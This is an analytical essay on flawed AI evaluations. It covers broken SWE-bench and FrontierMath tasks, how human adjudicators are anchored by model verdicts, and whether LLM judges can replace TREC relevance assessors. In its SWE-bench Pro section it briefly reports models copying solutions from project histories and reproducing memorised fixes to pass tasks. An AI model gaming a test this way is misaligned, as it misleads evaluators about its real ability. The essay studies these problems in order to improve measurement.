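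OpenAI knew in 2024 that many of these tests were unfair. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task about a setting that the software ignored. To pass, a solution had to display a warning whose exact wording the project's programmers had worked out in a discussion the model couldn't see.

To find such tasks, 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one serious objection was enough to remove a task. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Part of that rise may reflect easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected from removing impossible tasks.

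Even this strict screening left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for behavior that the task didn't specify. One task described a single fault in a function for modular roots, but its tests covered three. The other seven tasks had assorted faults.

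OpenAI used o3's failures only to choose which tasks to audit, and the engineers decided what was wrong with the tasks. The failures were still useful evidence, because a strong model's repeated failure on a task is a reason to recheck the task's tests. The 2024 developers were also not necessarily experts in the projects they reviewed, and they had to imagine which valid solutions a test might reject.

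If none of the 82 faulty tasks could be passed, the highest possible score on the 500 tasks would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which is consistent with models approaching that limit.

### When a model passes an impossible task

Some models had passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that this setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that its training data included the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

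A wrong key can therefore reverse a ranking if some models have seen it. In the example with 1,000 problems, suppose a model solves 95% of the 900 sound problems and has memorised 60 of the 100 wrong keys. It scores (855 + 60) / 1,000, or 91.5%, while a perfect system that has memorised nothing scores 90%. Wrong keys can also help detect memorisation, since a model that matches many of them has probably seen them.

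FrontierMath is harder to memorise because its problems are private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it. OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on those whose solutions Epoch withholds. In Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI has and 55% on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these scores are no evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro benefited from the access.

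### SWE-bench Pro: agents and engineers read the same tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, but it withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in which models did much more of the auditing.

1. An automated filter went through the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
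2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement, which was that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the 731).
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own view before they looked at the automated analysis, which reduces anchoring. They counted 249 tasks as broken (34.1%).

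OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Unlike Epoch, it reported enough to calculate the number of false flags. The researcher rejected 86 of the filter's 286 flags (30%), while the engineers rejected 37 (13%). Even those 37 tasks may have had problems, because "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. OpenAI doesn't explain how it classified the 37.

The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, although both covered the same code. Unlike the correctness of a mathematical answer, whether a programmer could reasonably have inferred an unstated requirement is a matter of judgment. The agents could search nearby code for conventions that settled the question, which may have led the researcher to excuse more tasks. Or the engineers may have noticed faults that the agents missed. The engineers named tests that accept incomplete solutions as the main fault in 9.4%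 of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

A model can score higher than the share of sound tasks, partly because of such lenient tests. About 30% of the tasks were broken, yet the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. That is about 587 tasks, while the engineers counted only 482 without faults, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all of these. Lucky guesses at unstated requirements probably explain some, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. A score of 80.3% on this test could be too low or too high, and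 nobody can tell which without checking the individual tasks.

### Auditing only what strong models fail

The February audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so faulty tasks were bound to be more common among them than in the whole benchmark. Across all 500 tasks, at least 82, or 16.4%, are faulty. This is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

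Choosing tasks this way focuses expert time where faults are likely, but it mainly finds faults that make scores too low. When a test is too lenient, or a model matches a wrong answer key, the result looks like a success and nobody rereads it. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, 100 have tests that reject every solution and another 100 have tests that accept anything. A model that can correctly solve 80% of the tasks scores 74%. If the team repairs only the faulty tasks that the model failed, its score rises to 82%, which is two points too high. The FDA's warning about discrepant resolution applies here too, because rechecking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it.

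Different faulty tasks can hamper different models, so a team that rereads and repairs only the tasks its own model failed gives that model an advantage. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test when its models fail, although it gained little here by giving up two benchmarks on which scores were high and rising. Anyone can check the complaint about `get_annotation` because SWE-bench is public, but outsiders have to trust Epoch on nearly every correction to FrontierMath.

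The filter in the Pro audit covered all 731 tasks, which is better than starting from one model's failures. People had the final say on the 286 tasks it flagged, but they didn't review the other 445, so they couldn't find any faults the filter missed there. An online discussion, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, includes an account by someone who audited the entire set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is one person's count, but it isn't far from OpenAI's figures if we leave out tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, since a model can still pass those. The engineers' figure then falls to 24.7% and the agents' to 23.3%.

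Engineers could estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged ones, as the CyberGym auditors did with tasks on which their models agreed. If they read 60 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found three broken, that would suggest about 22 of the 445 were broken, with a 95% interval from 8 to 61. With five engineers per task, this would take 300 reviews, on top of the 1,430 OpenAI had already paid for. Epoch could do the same with its 203 unchanged problems, though each would take a mathematician far longer to review.

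Epoch has since tried to do without answer keys. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 problems for which a model must write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Experts don't need to know the answers in advance, so there is no answer key to get wrong. People still have to check that the Lean version of each problem matches what the mathematicians meant. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch had an AI write the other 18. They have passed Epoch's first review, but Epoch warns that they may contain errors because its staff are not Lean experts.

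## Second looks at disputed cases: how often the judge was right

The FrontierMath and SWE-bench reviews found many faults in answers that experts had set. Teams that grade summaries, chat replies or proofs also have reason to doubt their human labels. When a model judge contradicts a label, they often ask someone to recheck the case. Four studies from 2026 did this and got very different results, partly because their adjudicators saw different information.

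Atasoy and colleagues rechecked labels for whether a news summary contains a hallucination, meaning a claim that the article doesn't support. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities but no explanation. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three inexpensive models to grade proofs of olympiad problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer judge that check final answers against an answer key.

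| Study | Disputes reviewed | Adjudicator | What the adjudicator saw | Whose verdict stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atasoy and colleagues | 41 of 41 and 100 of 242 | Two of the authors | The old label and both models' verdicts and reasons | A model's, against the old label, in 22 of 41 and 78 of 100 |
| Li and colleagues | All 163 in a subset of 990 items | A team member, with an author deciding 39 items | Only the question, any evidence and the answers | Judges split: GPT-6 82, JEV 8, undecided 18. Both judges against the label: judges 30, label 9, undecided 16 |
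| Grayzel | 40 of 121 | GPT-5.5 | The problem, a reference solution and the proof | Judges 18, human 22 |
| Ballon and colleagues | 100 of 338 | Two mathematicians, both authors | The judges' output, with help from models on hard cases | The newer judge's in 81 of 84 cases, leaving out faulty problems and keys |

Ballon and colleagues report that one judge was right in 81 of 84 disagreements with another judge (96.4%). That figure doesn't measure how often a judge is right when it disagrees with a human label.

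### When the adjudicators see the verdicts

In the summary study, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported words they found. The adjudicators read these reasons and quotes, along with the old label, before giving their own verdicts. They worked separately at first and agreed on 36 of the 41 disputes in the QAGS-C dataset and 83 of the 100 in the SummEval dataset. They then discussed the rest.

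If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the case was settled by a majority vote among the old label, the two models' labels and the two adjudicators' labels. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so the old label was always overturned when both models disagreed with it. At most 22 of the 141 cases can have gone to this vote, so it can't explain most of the overturned labels. It is still a poor rule, because the models' own labels help determine whether the models are counted as right.

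The kind of dispute mattered more. In 78 cases, the summary had passed under the old label, but at least one model quoted words from it as unsupported. The adjudicators accepted the objection in 72 of these cases (92%). In the other 63 cases, the summary had failed under the old label but at least one model passed it, and the adjudicators changed the label in only 28 (44%).

A quoted phrase is easy to check against the article, which is a good reason to accept so many of these objections. But quoting it also draws the reader's attention to one possible fault and presents it as an error. The adjudicators overturned 56 of SummEval's 61 disputed passes, although three experts had given each one the top score. Those experts may well have missed the same small error, but the adjudicators may also have applied a stricter standard, since each used their own definition of hallucination.

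### How seeing a verdict changes a decision

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, measured how seeing a machine's verdict first affects people's judgments. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A made-up AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the rating, and the other judged it afterwards.

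In the third case, where the rating was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the rating gave the answer that fitted the statements, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Correct ratings helped in the other two cases, where 63% of the people who saw them first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided.

Judging first didn't protect people's final answers. When the people who judged first saw the wrong rating and could revise, the share with the right answer fell from 66% to 43%. The other group had scored 34% at the same step, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up with the AI's verdict. Another 32 chose the middle option, a medium probability of guilt, so the rating mostly made people less sure of a correct answer.

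In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, wrong ratings again pulled judgments away from the statements. The participants were laypeople who saw only a verdict, without an explanation. Experts who can check a specific claim may be better at resisting wrong ratings, although a fluent explanation could also be more persuasive than a verdict alone.

Seeing the verdict can improve accuracy on average. If people's errors in the first two cases were independent, the percentages above imply that a correct rating raised accuracy on each case from about 59% to 79%, a gain of 20 points, compared with a loss of 29 points from a wrong rating. On these rough figures, the rating would help overall if it were right more than about 60% of the time.

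A team might accept that tradeoff if it only wants good labels, but not if it wants to know how often its judge is right, because the labels will lean towards the judge's answer even when that answer is wrong.

### Persuaded or corrected?

An influential result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) has the same difficulty. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose the better of two chatbot answers. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed them GPT-4's explanation and gave them three options: call the explanation reasonable and keep their choice, call it reasonable and change their choice, or call it wrong.

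When people disagreed with GPT-4, they found its explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. In 41%, they found the explanation reasonable but kept their own verdict, so the 75% can't be the share of disputes that GPT-4 got right.

The 34% is harder to interpret. It is consistent with label error, because GPT-4's explanation may have included something the person had missed. In the paper's example, a user asks for headlines that address the ethical dilemmas of bio-energy, and GPT-4 criticizes one answer for ignoring them. A person who had overlooked that part of the request would have good reason to change their vote.

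But the 34% could also reflect anchoring, because GPT-4 could write a fluent argument for either answer. In one comparison of answers about Japanese business etiquette, it picked whichever answer came first as the more detailed one. On pairs of similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. People who had chosen the better answer could therefore receive a convincing argument for the worse one.

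Some of the choices may also have been close to ties. People agreed with each other on 81% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, so on some pairs it may have taken little to change someone's mind.

Telling persuasion apart from correction would have required a comparison group. Zheng and colleagues could have taken cases where the person and GPT-4 agreed, asked GPT-4 to argue for the other answer, and shown people that argument. If about 30% had changed their choice there too, most of the 34% would probably have been persuasion. If only 5% had, correction would be the better explanation. The researchers showed GPT-4's explanation only after a disagreement, so we can't tell from their result which explanation is right.

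### What blind review found

Li and colleagues kept this influence out of the first reading. Their annotator saw neither the labels nor the judges' verdicts and didn't know which items were in dispute. A program shuffled the order of paired answers. The annotator could consult reference works and run code but couldn't use AI assistants.

The 183 items included 20 controls on which both judges agreed with the label. For pairs of answers, the annotator could choose one answer, call both acceptable, call neither acceptable, or say they couldn't tell. Li and colleagues counted the last three choices as undecided.

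| Dataset | When the judges split: GPT-6 / JEV / undecided | When both judges contradicted the label: judges / label / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (general preferences) | 17 / 5 / 7 | 5 / 4 / 5 |
| JudgeBench (hard reasoning, maths, code and knowledge) | 57 / 1 / 11 | 1 / 4 / 10 |
| HaluEval (answers checked against evidence) | 8 / 2 / 0 | 24 / 1 / 1 |

In the summary study, when both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 70 of 84 cases (83%). The HaluEval result gives this finding some support. On a similar task, the blind annotator sided with the judges in 24 of 26 cases (92%), so rates this high can occur without anchoring.

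The labeling errors went in different directions, though. In 23 of those 24 HaluEval cases, an answer was labeled hallucinated although the evidence supported it. HaluEval supplies one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question, so if the answer meant to be hallucinated happens to be right, its label is wrong. In SummEval, most of the overturned labels changed from pass to fail. A blind review of those summaries would be much better evidence than a comparison with HaluEval.

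On JudgeBench, when both judges disagreed with the label, they were almost never clearly right, and in most of those cases neither side was. When two strong judges both disagree with a human label, the label may be wrong in one dataset and the question ambiguous in another, so no single percentage for how often the judge is right will apply to both.

Correcting the labels also changed which judge scored higher. On the 240 HaluEval answers in the subset, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7% against the original labels. With the clear human corrections, GPT-6 scored 98.3% and JEV scored 95.8%, so a team that chose between them using the original labels would have picked the one that made more real errors.

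The blind review had weaknesses. The plan called for a second person to read every item, but Claude Fable 5.1 did the second reading instead. An author who had already seen the overall results settled the 39 items on which the two readings differed. The person and Claude agreed much less on RewardBench (kappa 0.29) than on JudgeBench (0.74) or HaluEval (0.81), so the RewardBench results are much less certain.

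### When the adjudicator works under the judge's limits

Grayzel also hid the earlier verdicts, but used a model as the adjudicator. Expert graders had scored 1,000 proofs from 0 to 7, and a score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The three cheap judges, as a group, passed a proof only if each of them gave it at least 6. They passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed and failed 76 that the grader had passed.

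GPT-5.5 regraded 25 of the false passes and 15 of the false fails. It agreed with the judges on 10 of the false passes and 8 of the false fails, or 18 of 40 in total (45%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 60%). False passes made up a larger share of this sample than of all disputes. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes raises the figure to 48%.

A coin would give much the same result. The split could mean that half the disputes were judge errors and half were label errors, or that GPT-5.5 couldn't reliably tell which was which. Suppose it picks the wrong side in a share *e* of disputes, whichever side is right, and the judges are really right in a share *j*. It will then back the judges in this share of cases:

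*j* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *j*) × *e*

If this comes to 45% and GPT-5.5 errs in 10% of disputes, the judges were right in about 44% of them. If GPT-5.5 errs in 40%, the judges were right in only 25%. Grayzel used no control items, so the study has no direct estimate of GPT-5.5's error rate, *e*.

The scoring scale was also a problem, because most of the false passes may come from rounding. The prompt limited the judges to scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7, but 32 of the 45 false passes had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge that agreed with a human grade of 5 would have to round up to 6, the nearest available score, and so pass the proof.

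GPT-5.5 used the same prompt and scale, so it couldn't give a 4 or 5 either. When it agreed with the human that a false pass should have failed, it gave the proof a 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points from the human grade, so the two still disagreed sharply about the proof's quality. Many of the explanations depended on a technical rule, such as whether a proof may cite a well-known theorem without proving it, which a stronger model can't settle unless the rubric specifies it.

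Ballon and colleagues worked on questions with firmer answers. Their older judge, Omni-Judge, often rejected answers that were equal to the answer key but written differently. For instance, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key had 1/2 + √93/6. The newer judge, GPT-5 mini, accepted it. A mathematician can check that two expressions are equal without relying on either judge, so knowing the verdicts probably did little harm in such cases.

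For harder cases, the mathematicians consulted a group of models that included GPT-5, which had written the answers under review. This was a conflict of interest, although the mathematicians could check GPT-5's argument step by step.

The 96.4% figure also leaves out 14 disputes with a faulty problem or answer key. GPT-5 mini made nine errors in these, and Omni-Judge made five. With these disputes included, Omni-Judge was wrong in about 88% of the cases where one judge was clearly wrong.

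One of the 14 asked for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but GPT-5 described an infinite family that includes (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini failed this correct answer because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge passed it, but for bad reasons. An adjudicator can score GPT-5 mini's verdict as wrong on the mathematics or as right under its instructions, so the team has to specify which standard applies.

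### Having experts verify a model's labels

The blind HaluEval review suggests that models can find labels that need correcting, and Atasoy and colleagues recommend having models help people recheck old labels. Teams are often told they can save expert time in a similar way, by having a model write the labels and an expert verify them. But the expert then sees the model's answer before judging, and in Agudo and colleagues' experiment, that order lowered accuracy when the machine was wrong.

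That experiment imitated RisCanvi, a system that rates inmates in Catalonia for their risk of reoffending. Officials there confirm or change each rating, and they disagree with only 3.2% of them. Yet only 18% of the inmates rated high risk went on to reoffend. These figures show that a high confirmation rate is weak evidence of accuracy, but not that officials should have changed most ratings, since a high-risk inmate may still be unlikely to reoffend.

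A team can measure how much its experts rely on the model's labels. It could have them verify 100 randomly chosen model labels and label another 100 outputs without help. Suppose they change 4% of the labels they verify, but their unaided labels differ from the model's 15% of the time. Seeing the model's label would have reduced disagreement by about 11 percentage points. Some of that reduction may come from the model helping the experts avoid mistakes, so someone who has seen neither set of labels needs to review a sample of the differences.

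Verified labels are most misleading when they are used to test the model that wrote them. In this example, the model would seem to agree with the experts 96% of the time, compared with 85% when the experts worked alone. Such labels may be good enough for training a classifier or sorting customer complaints, but for calibration the experts have to reach their verdict before they see the model's label.

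### A fair second look

In the earlier example of 200 labelled cases with 30 disagreements, the team could give an adjudicator those 30 cases mixed with 30 randomly chosen cases on which the judge and the label agreed. The adjudicator would see each output and the written criterion, but no verdicts, explanations or model names. At six or seven minutes per case, the work would take six to seven hours.

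The adjudicator must also be able to give any grade the original human could give. In the proof study, that would have meant allowing scores from 0 to 7 and applying the pass mark afterwards. If the criterion has changed since the original labels were made, the team should decide which version to use before the second look.

Blinding hides useful evidence from the adjudicator, such as a quotation that exposes a real error. The team can recover this evidence by recording the blind verdict first, then showing the adjudicator both explanations. The adjudicator may change the verdict if they can name a fact they missed, such as a sentence in the refund reply that gives the amount. They shouldn't change it just because an explanation seems reasonable. The team keeps both verdicts and uses the blind one to measure the judge's accuracy.

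The 30 agreed cases are the controls. Without them, the adjudicator knows that every item is disputed and may look for faults. Controls also reveal errors that the judge and the label share, as the audit of agreed passes did in the tutor study. Ballon and colleagues found 28 problems with a missing figure where GPT-5 rightly asked for more information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A review of only the cases where the two judges disagreed would have found just one of these errors.

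A reversed control may be a shared error or the adjudicator's own mistake, so another person should read it. Small sets of controls also leave a lot of uncertainty. Li and colleagues' annotator reversed none of their 20 controls and was undecided on two, but the true reversal rate could still be as high as 16%. If the adjudicator in the example reversed 2 of the 30 controls, the estimate for all 170 agreed cases would be about 11 reversals, with an interval from 3 to 36.

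Letting the adjudicator mark a case as undecided keeps guesses out of the result. If the adjudicator backs the judge on 12 disputes, backs the label on 12 and can't decide on 6, the judge was right in between 40% and 60% of the 30 disputes. The team should record why each case is undecided, such as an unclear criterion or a gap in the adjudicator's knowledge. If the adjudicator lacks the knowledge to decide, the case should go to someone who has it.

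The adjudicator should also be independent: someone who neither wrote the labels nor built or tuned the judge, and who gains nothing from a higher score. Three of the four studies relied on members of the research team, who may have hoped for a particular result, and the fourth used another language model. A stronger model from another company may share the judge's errors, so it isn't fully independent either. It can still help by running code or finding the relevant passage, but only after the adjudicator has recorded a verdict.

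## TREC: whether a model can replace the human assessor

Disputes over single verdicts matter less to people who build search engines, because they mostly want to know which of several systems is best. A judge can rank the systems correctly despite being wrong about many documents, and can pick the wrong winner despite being right about nearly all of them. Researchers have argued about this most at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991.

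### From relevance judgments to a ranking

TREC consists of tracks, each built around one kind of search. Every team in a track gets the same documents and the same topics, which are statements of what a user needs to know. A team submits one or more runs, each containing a system's ranked list of documents for each topic. Assessors paid by NIST then read documents and record a relevance judgment for each one, rating how well it answers the topic.

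A collection may hold over 100 million passages, too many for anyone to read. The organisers therefore pool the top results from the submitted runs, and the assessors read only the pool. Anything outside it counts as irrelevant. Soboroff (2024) estimates in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a typical track still takes six contractors two to four weeks.

In the 2024 track discussed below, assessors graded passages from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing an answer). A common measure, nDCG, turns these grades into a score. It divides each grade by a number that grows with the passage's rank *r*, so that good passages count for more near the top, and adds up the results:

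DCG = sum of grade / log₂(*r* + 1)

Suppose a system's first three passages have grades of 3, 0 and 2, and no other passage is relevant. Its DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4. The ideal order (3, 2, 0) would give 4.26, so its nDCG is 4 / 4.26, or 0.94. The system's overall score is its average nDCG over all topics, and these averages determine the ranking of systems. nDCG@20 counts only the first 20 passages.

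Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same systems agree. It is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and a tau of 0 means half the pairs are reversed.

People also disagree about relevance, but Soboroff cites a well-known 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that these disagreements hardly affect how the systems rank. If one assessor can stand in for another, perhaps a model can too.

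### UMBRELA in the 2024 track

UMBRELA is an open-source model judge that reproduces a method developed at Microsoft's Bing search engine. It gives GPT-4o a query, a passage and the four grades, and prompts it for a score. Its developers reported in *UMBRELA* (2024) that results based on its judgments correlated significantly with results based on human judgments on TREC tracks from 2019 to 2023.

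Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, then tried it during a live evaluation, the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. They studied only the search half, with 77 runs from 19 teams. The 301 topics came from recent Bing queries, so GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen judgments on them. The researchers compared four procedures:

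- In fully manual judging, assessors graded the whole pool for 27 topics.
- In filtered judging, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors graded the rest for 29 other topics without seeing its grades.
- In post-edited judging, UMBRELA removed the same kind of passage, and assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them. This covered another 30 topics.
- In automatic judging, UMBRELA graded all 301 topics alone.

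| UMBRELA's nDCG@20 compared with | Tau for the overall ranking | Average tau within one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual judging | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtered judging | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Post-edited judging | 0.867 | 0.718 |

A tau of 0.89 means that UMBRELA and the assessors ranked about one pair of runs in 18 in opposite orders. Within a single topic they disagreed on more than one pair in five, but many of these errors cancelled out when averaged across topics. With only a third of the manually judged topics, the overall tau fell to about 0.77. The number of topics therefore matters as well as the quality of the judge. This favors automation, because a model can cover 301 topics when assessors have time for 27.

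UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave a grade of 0 to 32% of the passages on the manual topics, while the assessors gave a 0 to about 52%. Leniency does little harm to the ranking if the judge is equally lenient toward every system.

UMBRELA was probably right in some of the cases where it and the assessor disagreed. One query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, and the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA gave the passage 0, and the researchers agreed with that grade. In another case, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a set of clues that described the Roman general Marius without naming him, while the assessor gave it 0.

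Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judging when the aim is to rank systems. They also found no obvious benefit from human help, although filtering and post-editing still left assessors with about 60% of the reading. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. Each procedure used different topics, so we can't tell whether post-editing brings the ranking closer to the one manual judging would have given for the same topics. The higher agreement within post-edited topics may also be partly due to anchoring. No two assessors independently judged the same topics, so we also can't tell whether UMBRELA differed from the assessors more than they would have differed from each other.

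### Agreeing on the documents but not on the winner

Suppose four systems each return five passages on how to dispose of electronic devices, with no passage appearing twice. For simplicity, a system's score is the number of relevant passages it returns. The judge and the assessor disagree on two of the 20 passages. System A returns advice on wiping a laptop before selling it, which the assessor accepts and the judge rejects. System B returns a page on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the judge accepts and the assessor rejects.

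| System | Relevant, according to the assessor | Relevant, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The assessor and the judge agree on 90% of the passages, but the assessor ranks system A first and the judge ranks B first. Five of the six pairs of systems are in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Adding six weaker systems that both rank identically below D raises tau to 0.96, because only one of the 45 pairs is reversed, but the judge still ranks the wrong system first.

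More topics would help if the judge's errors were random, because the errors would favor A about as often as B, but not if the judge regularly preferred the kind of passage that B returns.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) found a similar pattern in the UMBRELA data. Removing the 15 weakest systems lowered tau only from 0.89 to 0.84, but among the 20 best systems it was 0.51, which means about 24% of system pairs were reversed. This is a serious problem for researchers, who usually have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

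But the best systems also tend to have similar scores, and the human ranking is based on only 27 topics, so a second human assessor might also have reordered some of those systems. The 0.51 shows that UMBRELA did not reproduce the human ranking of the top systems, but it does not show how much of the difference came from UMBRELA's errors.

### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff, who works at NIST and co-wrote the UMBRELA study, objects to model-made answer keys on principle. A system loses points when it is right and the key is wrong, as happened with FrontierMath, so no system can score higher than the key. Soboroff therefore expects a new model to look worse than the older model that made the key.

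He acknowledges that a human key also has this limit, but accepts it because search systems exist to help people, which makes human performance a sensible ideal. A model's performance is a poor ideal if the systems under test already use that model or a better one.

The ceiling distorts the ranking of systems less than it distorts their scores, provided that the systems and the judge make different mistakes. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, a new system on 95%, and an older one on 85%, and that both systems' errors are independent of the judge's. A third system uses the same model as the judge.

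| System | Actually right | Agrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 95% | 86% |
| Older system | 85% | 78% |
| The judge's own model | 90% | 100% |

The new system ranks above the older one, although its score is too low. The judge's model ranks first even though it is less accurate than the new system. Soboroff's prediction therefore holds when a new model competes with the judge's model or a close relative, but not in every comparison.

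An experiment that Soboroff and two colleagues published in 2001 is an extreme example of the effect of a bad answer key. When they marked random documents from the pool as relevant and rescored the systems, the best systems looked like the worst. Relevant documents tend to appear in many runs; in one TREC evaluation, they appeared in 11 on average, and irrelevant ones in three. Choosing at random from everything the runs had returned therefore mostly rewarded systems for returning documents that many others also returned. The best systems scored poorly because they found documents that the others missed.

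Soboroff does accept some uses of models, such as detecting assessors' mistakes or supplying rough training data. A model could even create the answer key if it had more information than the systems being tested, for example from training on human judgments about the same topics.

### When a system contains its own judge

In the table above, the third system wins because it shares the judge's mistakes. Researchers call this circularity, and a team can cause it deliberately. For the 2024 track, a team from the University of Waterloo, where Clarke works, pooled results from 15 of its own preliminary runs. It had GPT-4o grade them, compare the best passages in pairs and set the final order. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors. The team used a different prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping a judge's prompt secret may offer little protection.

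Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if everyone used UMBRELA, because one run designed to fool a judge doesn't show how much ordinary systems benefit. They sorted each run's passages by UMBRELA's grades and then scored the new order twice, once with those grades and once with the human ones. Among the 60 best systems, tau between the two system rankings was 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means seven of the ten pairs were reversed. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human grades.

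The simulation is a worst case, because the systems used exactly the grades that later scored them. If the judge and the systems used different models, they would share only some of their errors. But sorting by UMBRELA's grades also consistently improved the runs when human assessors graded them. Honest developers therefore have a good reason to build the judge into their systems, and its scores become less informative as more of them do so.

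*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an earlier paper that warned about circularity, also considers two replies. A judge might be too expensive to run as a search system, or it might have information that the search system lacks. The paper concedes that the cost argument fails if developers use the judge only to reorder a few top results. The Waterloo team did this openly with another run, which lifted a baseline from ninth to fourth place according to the human assessors' judgments. The argument about extra information is stronger, and it matches Soboroff's exception for a judge that has learned from human judgments.

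### What TREC did next

The 2025 RAG track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences, called narratives. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST assessors graded material for 22 of the 105 narratives. A group of models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the same material separately. Both used a scale from 0 to 4, based mainly on how many parts of the narrative a passage addressed.

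The two rankings of the 46 search runs were again similar. In the published nDCG@30 scores, people and models had the same top ten runs and the same top two. Within those ten, they ordered 11 of the 45 pairs differently, which gives a tau of 0.51, the same as Clarke and Dietz found for the previous year's top 20. But every reversal was among seven runs whose human scores were within 0.026 of each other, so many of these may have been near-ties. Either ranking would have given a researcher the same best run, but a different run in fourth place.

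Agreement on single passages was much lower. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic relevance judgments, and the best entries reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the NIST assessors. With five grades, many of the disagreements could be near misses, and these were not the organisers' own judges. Even so, it would be risky to trust such a judge on a particular passage just because similar judges rank whole systems well.

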